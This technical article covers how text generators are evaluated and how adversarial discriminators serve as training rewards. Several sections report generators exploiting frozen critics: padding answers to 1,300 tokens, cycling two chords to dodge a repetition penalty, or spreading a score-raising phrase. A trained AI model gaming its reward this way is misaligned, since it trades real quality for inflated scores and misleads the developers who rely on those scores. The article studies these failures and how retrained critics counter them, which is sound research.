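Amin and colleagues used GroupEval to test a change in how MDLM samples text. Without changing the model's weights, they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.9 and used less precise random numbers, which makes rare tokens even rarer. Each row is for a different number of steps, and each cell shows the results before and after the change.

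| Steps | Generative perplexity | Word entropy | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 → 102.2 | 5.79 → 5.35 | 3.85 → 4.36 | 6.00 → 7.57 |
| 64 | 154.9 → 41.3 | 5.71 → 5.27 | 4.69 → 5.00 | 8.28 → 8.79 |
| 256 | 115.5 → 28.1 | 5.66 → 5.13 | 4.92 → 5.99 | 8.67 → 9.02 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 → 21.8 | 5.63 → 5.01 | 5.15 → 5.47 | 8.07 → 8.75 |

Word entropy fell at every number of steps even though judged diversity rose, so a researcher who used entropy to measure variety would have rejected the new sampler. One reason for the mismatch is that MDLM independently draws the tokens it fills in at the same step, so it can pair "New" with "Angeles". Such pairings add different words without adding usable texts. At 16 steps, the share of invalid texts fell from 13.3% to 6.6% with the new sampler, and the valid texts covered more modes.

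With the default judge, the quality gain was statistically clear only at 256 steps. But all five judges that Amin and colleagues tried scored the new sampler higher on quality at each of these four settings, which strengthens the evidence. Diversity rose in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

They also compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a newer diffusion model trained to write well in few steps. DiDi-Instruct scored better in all eight comparisons, with perplexities 1.5 to 4.7 times lower under the two scoring models, GPT-2 large and Qwen3-8B. The table shows four of the comparisons, with the perplexity ratio under GPT-2 large.

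| Steps and sampler | Perplexity ratio in DiDi's favour | Quality, MDLM / DiDi | Diversity, MDLM / DiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, original | 4.58 | 3.77 / 3.77 | 6.88 / 4.27 |
| 16, new | 2.33 | 4.34 / 3.16 | 6.61 / 1.96 |
| 1,024, original | 3.31 | 5.09 / 4.33 | 7.85 / 5.24 |
| 1,024, new | 1.48 | 5.53 / 4.47 | 9.30 / 7.08 |

In the eight comparisons, each with 40 texts per model, MDLM scored higher on quality seven times and tied once, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The results show that DiDi-Instruct's much better perplexity did not come with higher judged quality, but they are weaker evidence that MDLM writes better. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeats chunks of sensible sentences, which lowers perplexity and can leave word entropy high.

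GroupEval's diversity score is less dependable than its quality score. Judges ranked the MDLM settings very similarly on quality (correlations of 0.90 to 0.95) but less similarly on diversity (0.48 to 0.90). For DiDi-Instruct's texts at 16 steps with the original sampler, the default judge gave a diversity score of 2.45, while another judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave 8.43. No human panel has checked how the judges sort texts into modes.

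Scoring small groups of texts also fails to detect collapse that shows only across many more texts. If a generator could write only 1,000 kinds of text, each equally often, about 97% of its groups of eight would contain no repeated kind and score a full 10. A generator with a million kinds would score only slightly higher on average.

### Comparing generated text with real text

Other distribution-level measures compare a large set of generated texts with a set of reference texts. MAUVE sorts the texts into clusters by their features, usually from GPT-2 large, and compares how the generated and reference texts are spread over the clusters. A generator that writes only one kind of text puts its texts in one cluster and none in the others.

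Energy distance uses the distances between texts, which it also represents by numerical features:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are independent generated texts, $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent reference texts, and the bars denote the distance between two texts. Suppose the only feature is a single number, and half of the reference texts have the value 0 and half have 2. A faithful generator's texts are 1 away from the reference texts on average. A collapsed generator that always writes a text with the value 0 has the same average distance, so the first term is the same for both. But the faithful generator's texts are also 1 away from each other on average, giving $2-1-1=0$, while the collapsed generator's texts are 0 apart, giving $2-0-1=1$.

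Franca and Tong added a measure based on data compression, Jeffreys coding divergence. They fit one compression program to real text and another to generated text, then count the extra bits each one needs for the other's kind of text. Many extra bits on real text mean the generator leaves out part of what people write, and many extra bits on generated text mean it writes things that people do not. ELF-M, a diffusion model, had 0.181 extra bits per byte on real text and 0.050 on generated text, which suggests believable text with too little variety. Periodic-400 had 5.94 on real text, compared with at most 0.48 for any trained model.

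All of these measures miss some errors. The MAUVE score with GPT-2 features hardly changes with errors early in a text, and it also depends on the number of texts. Every trained model scored higher with 128 samples than with 1,024, and one dropped from fourth place to eighth with the larger sample. The compression programs look back at most two and a half bytes, or two or three letters, so they cannot detect an incoherent argument.

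The measures also rank different models first. On web text, four generators each came first on at least one of the six measures that Franca and Tong used. The conventional token-by-token model led on MAUVE, Plaid on coding divergence, LangFlow on energy distance, and RePlaid on maximum mean discrepancy, which here compared how often short character sequences occur. On news text, Mirror-5000 scored better on that last measure than every trained model except LangFlow, even though half of each Mirror-5000 text is random tokens and the rest is a copy.

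Much of the disagreement comes from how each measure represents a text. Franca and Tong applied four distance formulas to the same features and got nearly identical rankings, with an average correlation of 0.97. But changing the model that supplied the features could move ELF-M from second place to ninth. They therefore recommend reporting several measures built on different features, along with a judge's ratings of single texts and separate checks for variety.

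Single-text scores still belong in that list. Among the twelve trained models, generative perplexity agreed closely with Nemotron's ratings (a correlation of 0.90), so it gives some evidence of fluency when no generator is exploiting it. Nemotron's ratings agreed moderately (0.67) with the judgments of nine people who compared 35-word openings. But the models with lower perplexity also tended to produce less varied text.

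### How similar are chatbots' answers?

Chatbot prompts rarely come with a set of human answers, so researchers usually compare a model's answers with each other. *Artificial Hivemind* selected 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model. It converted each answer into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of answers, which is 1 when their vectors point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

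Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. With min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

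These figures need a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request have something in common. The paper gives a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but notes that this only illustrates the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as calling time a river and calling it a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. The 61.2% in *Artificial Hivemind* is still two to three times as high, so this baseline accounts for only part of the effect.

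The effect persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on twelve topics, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between a model's own answers. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not change significantly.

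Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the prompts for comparison but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. The measurements do not show that training on rewards caused the sameness. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests that models may resemble each other because their developers use similar data or train on text from other models.

The same paper does show why a fixed score is a poor guide when several answers are good. It asked 25 people to judge each pair of answers and found that they often disagreed about which was better. Reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed. Even a score that reproduced the majority view perfectly would favour collapse. If 13 people preferred one answer and 12 the other, a generator trained only to maximise that score would score highest by always giving the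 first.

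## How does a discriminator supply what fixed scores lack?

A discriminator's score for a text falls when the generator writes that text more often than it appears among the reference texts, because the training program keeps updating the discriminator on the generator's latest outputs. If the generator repeats one excellent answer, the discriminator learns that this answer usually comes from the generator, and the reward for it drops.

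### The training loop

Yu and colleagues prepared both networks before the loop began. They trained the generator on next-token prediction, then trained the discriminator to tell its outputs from reference texts. The loop itself has five steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of texts.
2. The training program mixes them with an equal number of reference texts and trains the discriminator to tell the two apart. For each text $x$, the discriminator outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is a reference text.
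3. The generator writes new texts, and each one earns its $D(x)$ as a reward.
4. A policy-gradient update makes the better-rewarded texts more probable.
5. The program returns to step 1 with the updated generator.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) runs a version of this loop on current language models. The generator and the discriminator start as copies of the same model, with a classification layer added to the discriminator. Only the discriminator learns for the first 20 steps. In each step, the generator writes eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and the program adds one of the eight, picked at random, to the discriminator's training data to keep human and machine answers equal in number. Their method, VARL, multiplies $D(x)$ by the result of a pass-or-fail check, such as a set of unit tests, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it looks human-written.

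The reference texts can also come from another model. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the loop to train a student model to imitate a larger, proprietary one. The larger model's answers serve as references, and the method needs only their text, not the probabilities the model assigned to it.

### Why text needs reinforcement learning

The loop comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* and tested on images. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. An image generator turns random numbers into pixel values through a chain of smooth calculations. The discriminator's gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly to raise $D$, and backpropagation carries that information back to the generator's weights, so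 training doesn't need reinforcement learning.

The discriminator's gradient can guide an image generator because a pixel can become slightly brighter. In text, as Yu and colleagues point out, a small change to a token will probably not correspond to any other token in the vocabulary. The policy gradient avoids this problem because it needs only the discriminator's score, not its gradient.

As an alternative, *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) keeps backpropagation by replacing each sampled token with a weighted mixture, such as 0.7 of "cat", 0.2 of "dog" and 0.1 of other words, whose weights can change smoothly. But as *TaylorGAN* (2020) explains, the discriminator can recognise generated text from the mixtures alone, because real text always puts the full weight on one token. The generator may then learn to put more weight on a single token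 instead of producing better text.

Reinforcement learning with a discriminator as the reward came from research on imitation. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Ho and Ermon wanted a program to learn a physical skill from recordings of an expert, with no reward given. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's next action, much as a language model is trained to predict the next token, and its errors accumulate in the same way. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, but many versions require a full run of reinforcement learning every time they adjust that reward. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, alternates between single updates to a classifier that tells the expert's actions from the learner's and single updates to the learner, with the classifier's output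 as its reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that GANs pass gradients through the discriminator, while GAIL turns the discriminator's output into a reward.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, which used a humanoid body, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of training data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data on Reacher, a simpler task. Two older methods, which limited the reward to weighted combinations of fixed features, did worse than random actions on the Ant task. GAIL needed few expert recordings, but it needed about as much time in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

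### What an ideal discriminator measures

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of text $x$ among the reference texts and $q(x)$ the probability that the generator writes it. The usual training objective for the discriminator is to maximise

$$\sum_x \big[\,p(x)\log D(x)+q(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]$$

The first term rewards high scores for reference texts, and the second rewards low scores for generated ones. With no limits on the discriminator, it can choose the best $D(x)$ for each text separately. The derivative of one text's contribution is $p/D-q/(1-D)$, which is zero when

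$$D(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, in an equal mixture of reference and generated texts, the optimal discriminator's score $D(x)$ is the share of the copies of $x$ that are references. It follows that $D/(1-D)=p/q$, where $p$ is the probability of the text among the references and $q$ is its probability under the generator. A single score therefore shows how much more or less often the generator writes the text than it would if it matched the references.

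A fixed score depends only on the text, whereas $D$ also depends on $q$, so the linearity argument against fixed scores does not apply to $D$. The discriminator still receives one text at a time, but its weights retain the result of comparing that text with the others during training.

Strictly, $q$ is the distribution that the discriminator's training examples came from, which may differ from the generator's current distribution. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the choice of those examples as a design question. If they include old outputs, $q$ becomes a blend of the distributions of the current generator and its earlier versions.

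A real discriminator has to rely on features that recur across texts, because most long texts appear only once and it can't count copies of them. Suppose half of a generator's stories have a hero called Elara, compared with 1% of human stories. A discriminator that has learned only this difference would give the Elara stories a score of $0.01/(0.01+0.50)=0.02$ and all the others $0.99/(0.99+0.50)=0.66$. It can penalise an overused name even if no two stories are the same, but only if it has learned to detect the name.

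### An example with three sentences

Suppose the reference texts consist of three equally common sentences: "The train is late", "My tea is cold" and "The dog is asleep". The generator writes them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A grammar checker gives all three the same mark, so it provides no signal to change these probabilities.

A discriminator trained on 300 reference texts and 300 generated ones receives 100 reference copies and 240 generated copies of the train sentence, so the ideal score for that sentence is $100/340=0.29$. The tea and dog sentences each have 100 reference copies and 30 generated ones, so their ideal score is $100/130=0.77$. The reward now favours the two sentences that the generator produces too rarely.

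If the discriminator's weights stay fixed from this point on, it becomes another fixed score. The generator can earn the highest possible average, 0.77, by writing only "My tea is cold". Retraining the discriminator lowers that sentence's score to $0.33/(0.33+1)=0.25$, because the generator now produces it with probability 1.

| Generator's probabilities (train, tea, dog) | Retrained discriminator's scores | Average reward |
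|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.29, 0.77, 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0.25, 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |

The middle row also shows why the discriminator must be retrained in time. The train and dog sentences would each earn a perfect 1, but the generator never writes them. Every sample it does write earns 0.25, so the policy gradient has no differences in reward to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator must not train for too long without an update to the discriminator, or its outputs may collapse, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

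### What the average reward measures

With an ideal discriminator, the generator's average reward is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,D(x)=\sum_x\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Since $4pq=(p+q)^2-(p-q)^2$, each term equals $\frac{p+q}{4}-\frac{(p-q)^2}{4(p+q)}$. The probabilities $p$ and $q$ each add up to 1, so the first parts sum to one half. Damani and colleagues thus obtain

$$\sum_x q(x)\,D(x)=\frac12-\frac14\,\Delta(p,q),\qquad \Delta(p,q)=\sum_x\frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

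$\Delta$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no texts in common. In the first row of the example it is 0.44, which gives an average reward of $0.5-0.11=0.39$. The average reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when $q=p$.

The tea sentence shows the diminishing returns. Raising its probability from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.077 to the average reward, before counting the loss from whichever sentence it replaces. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.007. With a fixed score, the two changes would add the same amount.

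The divergence also penalises omissions heavily. Suppose a generator never writes half of what people write, but keeps the rest in the right proportions. It then writes each remaining text twice as often as people do, so each scores $1/3$ and the average reward falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Generative perplexity has no such penalty, because it depends only on how predictable the generator's own texts are. It stays the same if the missing half was as predictable as the rest, and improves if the missing half was harder to predict. An ideal discriminator lowers the reward in both cases, although a real one may fail to detect what is missing.

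Each update treats the discriminator as fixed, so it does not follow the exact slope of this average. Writing a text slightly more often also lowers its ideal score, and including that effect changes the slope from $D$ to $D^2$. In the example, the slopes become 0.09, 0.59 and 0.59 instead of 0.29, 0.77 and 0.77. Both versions favour the neglected sentences and give every text the same slope only when $q=p$, so small updates with regular retraining of the discriminator have the same target as updates that follow the exact slope.

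Other rewards based on $D$ lead to the same optimum but measure the distance to it differently. The table applies four such rewards to the generator with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence names come from Damani and colleagues.

| Reward | Average in the example | Average when $q=p$ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.39 | 0.50 | Vincze–Le Cam |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.57 | 0.69 | One-sided Jensen–Shannon |
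| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | 0.88 | 1 | Squared Hellinger |
| $\log\big(D/(1-D)\big)$ | −0.46 | 0 | Reverse Kullback–Leibler |

The second reward corresponds to the original GAN, where the generator is trained to lower the same quantity that the discriminator is trained to raise. With an ideal discriminator, this game minimises the full Jensen–Shannon divergence. GAIL does too, apart from an optional bonus for varied behaviour. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), this form of the game is mostly of interest because it is easy to analyse.

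Damani and colleagues chose plain $D$ because VARL multiplies the discriminator's reward by the pass-or-fail check. The last reward in the table can be negative, so a correct answer in an unusual style could get less than a wrong one, which gets 0. Plain $D$ is also the only one of the four rewards bounded above and below, which keeps rare texts from dominating an update.

These results describe an ideal case. Goodfellow and colleagues' proof that the generator converges to the reference distribution assumes that both networks can represent any function and that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each small generator update. Even then, training favors resemblance to the reference texts rather than quality. If 5% of the reference texts contain a spelling mistake, so will 5% of the ideal generator's texts.

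### What the discriminator has to be shown

A discriminator can compare texts only on what it receives as input. If it receives only some features $z$ of a text, the ideal score becomes $p(z)/(p(z)+q(z))$, so texts with the same features get the same score. Suppose a discriminator receives only the topic of a sentence, and two of three equally common reference sentences share a topic. The generator could drop one of the two and write the other twice as often, and every sentence would still score 0.5.

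A discriminator needs the prompt as well as the output. In *Adversarial Grammatical Error Correction*, Raheja and Alikaniotis (2020) trained models to correct sentences written by learners of English. One kind of discriminator received only the corrected sentence, and another also received the original. They also tried a fixed reward, GLEU, an overlap metric for grammar correction that is different from Google's translation metric of the same name. The table shows results for a Transformer generator with convolutional discriminators. Scores are $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision.

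| Reward | FCE | CoNLL-2014 | BEA-2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, next-token training only | 47.30 | 45.88 | 46.45 |
| Discriminator given the correction only | 43.45 | 41.52 | 46.31 |
| GLEU | 45.65 | 45.90 | 47.84 |
| Discriminator given both sentences | 50.04 | 47.10 | 49.13 |

A discriminator that wasn't given the original sentence made the generator worse on two of the test sets and left its performance about the same on the third. When Raheja and Alikaniotis gave this discriminator faulty sentences, it scored slightly wrong and badly wrong ones almost the same. It also could not check whether a correction kept the writer's meaning. They argue that a generator could earn a high reward by producing the same grammatical sentence for every input.

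A generator can succeed by repeating one grammatical sentence while the discriminator's scores depend mainly on grammar. A well-trained discriminator that keeps learning would give that sentence a lower score for appearing too often. But it would still fail to detect a generator that gave every learner a perfect correction of someone else's sentence, because the corrections as a whole would match the references exactly, so each would score 0.5.

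The discriminator given both sentences also beat GLEU on all three test sets. Raheja and Alikaniotis attribute this partly to how the discriminator changes along with the generator. The comparison can't confirm that, because the two rewards also differ in what they measure. GLEU counts matching word sequences, while the discriminator learns its own criteria. On development data, results were poor when the discriminator started with an accuracy of 65% or less, or 85% or more.

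For longer texts, the discriminator needs to assess the text as a whole. In *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built separate discriminators for coherence (how well all the sentences fit together) and cohesion (how well each sentence follows the one before). The generator received the first five sentences of a hotel or restaurant review and had to write the next five.

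The coherence discriminator compares the opening five sentences with the continuation and gives a score between −1 and 1. Its training examples of bad text were continuations from other reviews, real continuations with their sentences reordered, and combinations of both. It represents each sentence as the average of its word vectors, so it ignores word order within a sentence. The cohesion discriminator takes two adjacent sentences and uses word order. It learned from mismatched pairs and sentences with shuffled words. After "once you get there you are greeted by the staff", a good next sentence is "They explain everything to you", but not "You explain everything to them". The coherence discriminator could barely distinguish these two continuations because they contain almost the same words.

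An angry hotel review shows the opposite blind spot. It opens by complaining about the price and the shared bathroom. Its real continuation complains about the beds and the service, while a false one, taken from another review, praises the location and the clean rooms.

| Continuation | Average cohesion between its sentences | Coherence with the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Real, more complaints | 0.043 | 0.37 |
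| From another review, mostly praise | 0.031 | −0.20 |

The false continuation reads almost as smoothly from sentence to sentence as the real one. The contradiction becomes obvious only when the discriminator compares the continuation with the opening. In a harder test, the coherence discriminator had to find the real continuation of a hotel review among 100 false ones. Its best version ranked the real one first 26% of the time, which is well above chance but still far from reliable.

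Cho and colleagues then used both discriminators' scores as rewards while continuing next-token training. People who compared 200 pairs of hotel reviews preferred the retrained model's reviews to the original model's by 37% to 32% on coherence, with the rest neutral, and by 36% to 31% on cohesion. They preferred human-written reviews to the retrained model's on both measures. The gains over the original model are small, and the ratings do not show how much each discriminator contributed.

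Unlike the discriminators in the training loop, these two networks were never trained on the generator's outputs. They learned from real reviews and damaged copies of them, and their weights stayed fixed while the generator trained. Their scores for a review therefore don't depend on what else the generator writes. They can detect incoherence within a review, but they would not penalize the generator for writing the same coherent continuation for many similar openings.

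Giving a discriminator the full text can also cause problems. When Damani and colleagues trained a story generator with a discriminator that received full stories, the discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier, and the separate quality judge gave higher rewards, when the discriminator instead received short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The drawback, which follows from the formula for $z$, is that the generator can repeat a phrase in every story without penalty if the descriptions leave it out.

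For their bug-fixing experiments, Damani and colleagues used a different filter, which removed the model's reasoning before scoring. The human fixes contained only code, so the discriminator could otherwise have identified the model's answers from the reasoning alone. In all their VARL experiments, they also trained the discriminator only on outputs that had passed the pass-or-fail check. Otherwise it could have learned mainly to separate human work from obvious failures, which already received no reward.

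## Does the critic have to keep learning?

Generators often start to exploit a frozen critic within a few hundred training steps, producing texts that score well but read badly. In the same experiments, critics that kept learning from the generator's new texts stayed reliable far longer, and occasional updates were sometimes enough. Some experiments changed more than whether the critic was frozen, so they are weaker evidence that continued learning made the difference.

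### How a frozen critic fails

Write the critic's score for a text $x$ as

$$s(x)=v(x)+e(x)$$

where $v(x)$ is the text's real quality and $e(x)$ is the critic's error. Training the generator shifts probability towards texts with a high $s$, whether the high score comes from quality or from error. In an idealised version of policy-gradient training, the probability of a text after an amount of training $t$ is

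$$\pi_t(x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(x)\,e^{\,t\,s(x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting generator. Suppose one in 1,000 of its texts contains a phrase that raises the score from 0.60 to 0.95 without making the text any better, and all other texts score 0.60. At $t=20$, the odds of the phrase have grown by a factor of $e^{0.35\times 20}\approx 1{,}100$, so 52% of texts contain it. At $t=30$, 97% do. A developer who checked the critic on 500 of the original texts would more likely than not have missed the phrase entirely.

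Retraining the discriminator stops this growth because it learns to detect the phrase and gives it a score close to zero, as with the overused name Elara. A frozen discriminator keeps rewarding the phrase.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) also point out, in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, that a discriminator fitted only to the starting generator can reward features that no longer separate the generator's texts from the references. Suppose reference answers average 330 words and the generator's average 300. The discriminator may learn that longer answers are more likely to be references, which is useful until the generator's answers also average 330 words. If they then grow to 400, a frozen discriminator may still reward length, whereas retraining it on the 400-word answers would correct this.

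Concern about fixed fluency scores had led to retrained critics by 2021. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 to rewrite news paragraphs in simpler language. The reward multiplied scores for simplicity, fluency and coverage of the original content. A fixed language model gave the maximum fluency score if the new paragraph was at least as probable per token as the original. Because a generator can learn to exploit flaws in such a score, for instance by changing capitalisation, they added a RoBERTa-based discriminator that learned to tell original paragraphs from rewritten ones. They retrained it each time they had collected 2,000 examples.

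Readers finished a comprehension task 18% faster with the simplified texts than with the originals, although the simplified texts were also 13% shorter. Laban and colleagues did not test the discriminator's effect separately. When they removed the whole fluency component, the generator produced fragments such as "3,000 days on. The of.. To mark.", because very short sentences raise the simplicity score.

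### Direct comparisons of frozen and retrained discriminators

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compares the two kinds of critic directly. Its method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat. For each prompt $x$, the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer $y_T$ above the student's answer $y_S$ by lowering the loss

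$$-\log\sigma\big(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_S)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Here $D$ can be any number, and the student's reward is $D(x,y_S)$.

For the frozen version, the researchers first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They then trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two passes, fixed its weights and used it as the reward. For the adaptive version, they prepared the student and the discriminator for one pass and then trained them together for two. After about 300 steps against the frozen discriminator, the student began to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. With joint training, the researchers saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

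The jointly trained students also became wordier, but much less so. The answers of a 14-billion-parameter student grew from 322 to 439 tokens on average. GPT-4o scored them at 52.1, compared with 50.6 for a student that had only been fine-tuned and 51.7 for the teacher. The checkpoints for these tests were chosen partly by length, so the averages may understate how long answers became at other points in training. The fine-tuned student shared more word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet scored lower, so choosing between them by n-gram overlap would have meant picking the worse one.

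Joint training also depends on preparing the discriminator first. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method but 49.0 without the discriminator's preparatory pass, slightly below the 49.2 from fine-tuning alone.

Wiliński and colleagues ran an even more closely matched test. Their discriminator scores an answer on eight features, including its length and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. They fitted two discriminators to the same features in the same way, then froze one and kept refitting the other on the generator's recent answers.

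| Discriminator | Average length at the start | Average length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 574 tokens | 1,480 tokens |
| Refitted during training | 553 tokens | 648 tokens |

By the end of training, the frozen discriminator rated the generator's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own in over 90% of random pairings. In direct comparisons, a judge model preferred the answers from the run with the refitted discriminator 84.2% of the time. The two runs differed only in whether the discriminator kept learning, so this is some of the clearest evidence that freezing it causes the failure.

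A better frozen critic may only delay the generator's exploitation of it, if it helps at all. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports that generators solving a number puzzle exploited a frozen critic within a few hundred updates, even after the critic had more preliminary training. Updating the critic on the generator's current attempts kept the critic's estimates realistic. That critic predicts from an unfinished solution whether the final answer will be right, so the result is only indirect evidence about critics that judge finished texts.

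### Collapse in live music

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. The model has to choose each chord before it receives the melody note that sounds with it. Its main reward comes from frozen networks trained to distinguish real melody-chord pairings from mismatched ones.

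Models trained on this reward alone fall back on simple, repetitive chords that fit the melody. A fixed rule already penalised playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a model can avoid the penalty by alternating between two chords. One musician said of ReaLchords, an earlier system trained with these rewards, that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learns to tell the model's chord sequences from those of real songs, and rewarded the model with $-\log(1-D)$. To stop the discriminator from improving too quickly for the generator to learn from it, they limited its updates:

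- For the first 200 steps, the discriminator gets one update for every five of the generator's.
- After that, it gets an update only when its average reward over the last three steps is above 1, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63.

Over 1,000 generator updates, the discriminator had only 67, of which 27 came after the first 200 steps.

The table below shows results on test melodies and on a separate song collection that the model had not trained on. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord being played. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of chord sequences contains.

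| Chords from | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Fixed rewards | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Fixed rewards and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The fixed rewards improved harmony but reduced diversity. The discriminator restored about two-thirds of the diversity lost on the test songs, and harmony also rose slightly. When the model was trained with GRPO instead of PPO, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6.

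Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. They played a fixed melody, improvised through a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. The system with the discriminator had the highest average ratings for harmony, speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and sense of control. But ReaLchords had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for varied choices, so the discriminator may not explain the whole difference.

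The simulated tests show the discriminator's effect more clearly, because Wu and colleagues removed it and changed nothing else. They did not test a frozen discriminator, though, so their results show the value of having one rather than of updating it.

The system still needed fixed rules alongside the discriminator. When Wu and colleagues removed all the rules, the model exploited the remaining rewards by producing sequences that broke the chord format. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences fixed this, but harmony and diversity were slightly lower than in the full system.

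### A trained judge as the only reward

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that keeps learning can replace all other task rewards. In its method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), the generator writes its reasoning and then an answer. The judge, a separate language model, receives the question and the answer but not the reasoning. It outputs "A" for a reference answer or "B" for a generated one, and the reward is the probability it gives to "A". Answers in the wrong format earn zero and don't enter the judge's training data.

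RAL also limits the judge's learning. After a warm-up period, it skips updates to the judge while the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold, 75% in most experiments. It still forces an update after a set number of skips so that the judge never falls too far behind the generator.

Bou and colleagues first chose three tasks in which a program can check the answer, but used that program only to measure progress:

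- multiplying two four-digit numbers
- Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target using each given number once
- working out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a notation that writes its structure as a line of text

The smaller judges in the table were the same size as the generator. The Countdown column shows average reward, with 0.2 for a readable but wrong answer. The other columns show the share of correct answers.

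| Training | Multiplication | Countdown | Chemical formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Program that checks answers | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge's score multiplied by the program's | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, smaller judge | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

With a large enough judge, RAL beat training with the checking program on chemical formulas and matched it on multiplication and Countdown, where RAL's small leads are within the margin of error. However, Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the versions that used the program. Next-token training on the references was by far the best method on chemical formulas, but it failed almost completely at multiplication.

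The judge can help where a strict checker provides no signal. If all eight answers to a chemistry question are wrong, the checker scores them all the same, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. The judge can still rate some wrong answers as more plausible than others. On all three tasks, it tended to give higher scores to answers with smaller errors, and this relationship was stronger for larger judges.

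For two of these tasks, the judge's instructions gave it information beyond the references. The multiplication instructions described the references as exact products, and the Countdown instructions listed the rules of the puzzle. The judge therefore did not have to learn these conditions from examples, though it still had to determine which answers met them.

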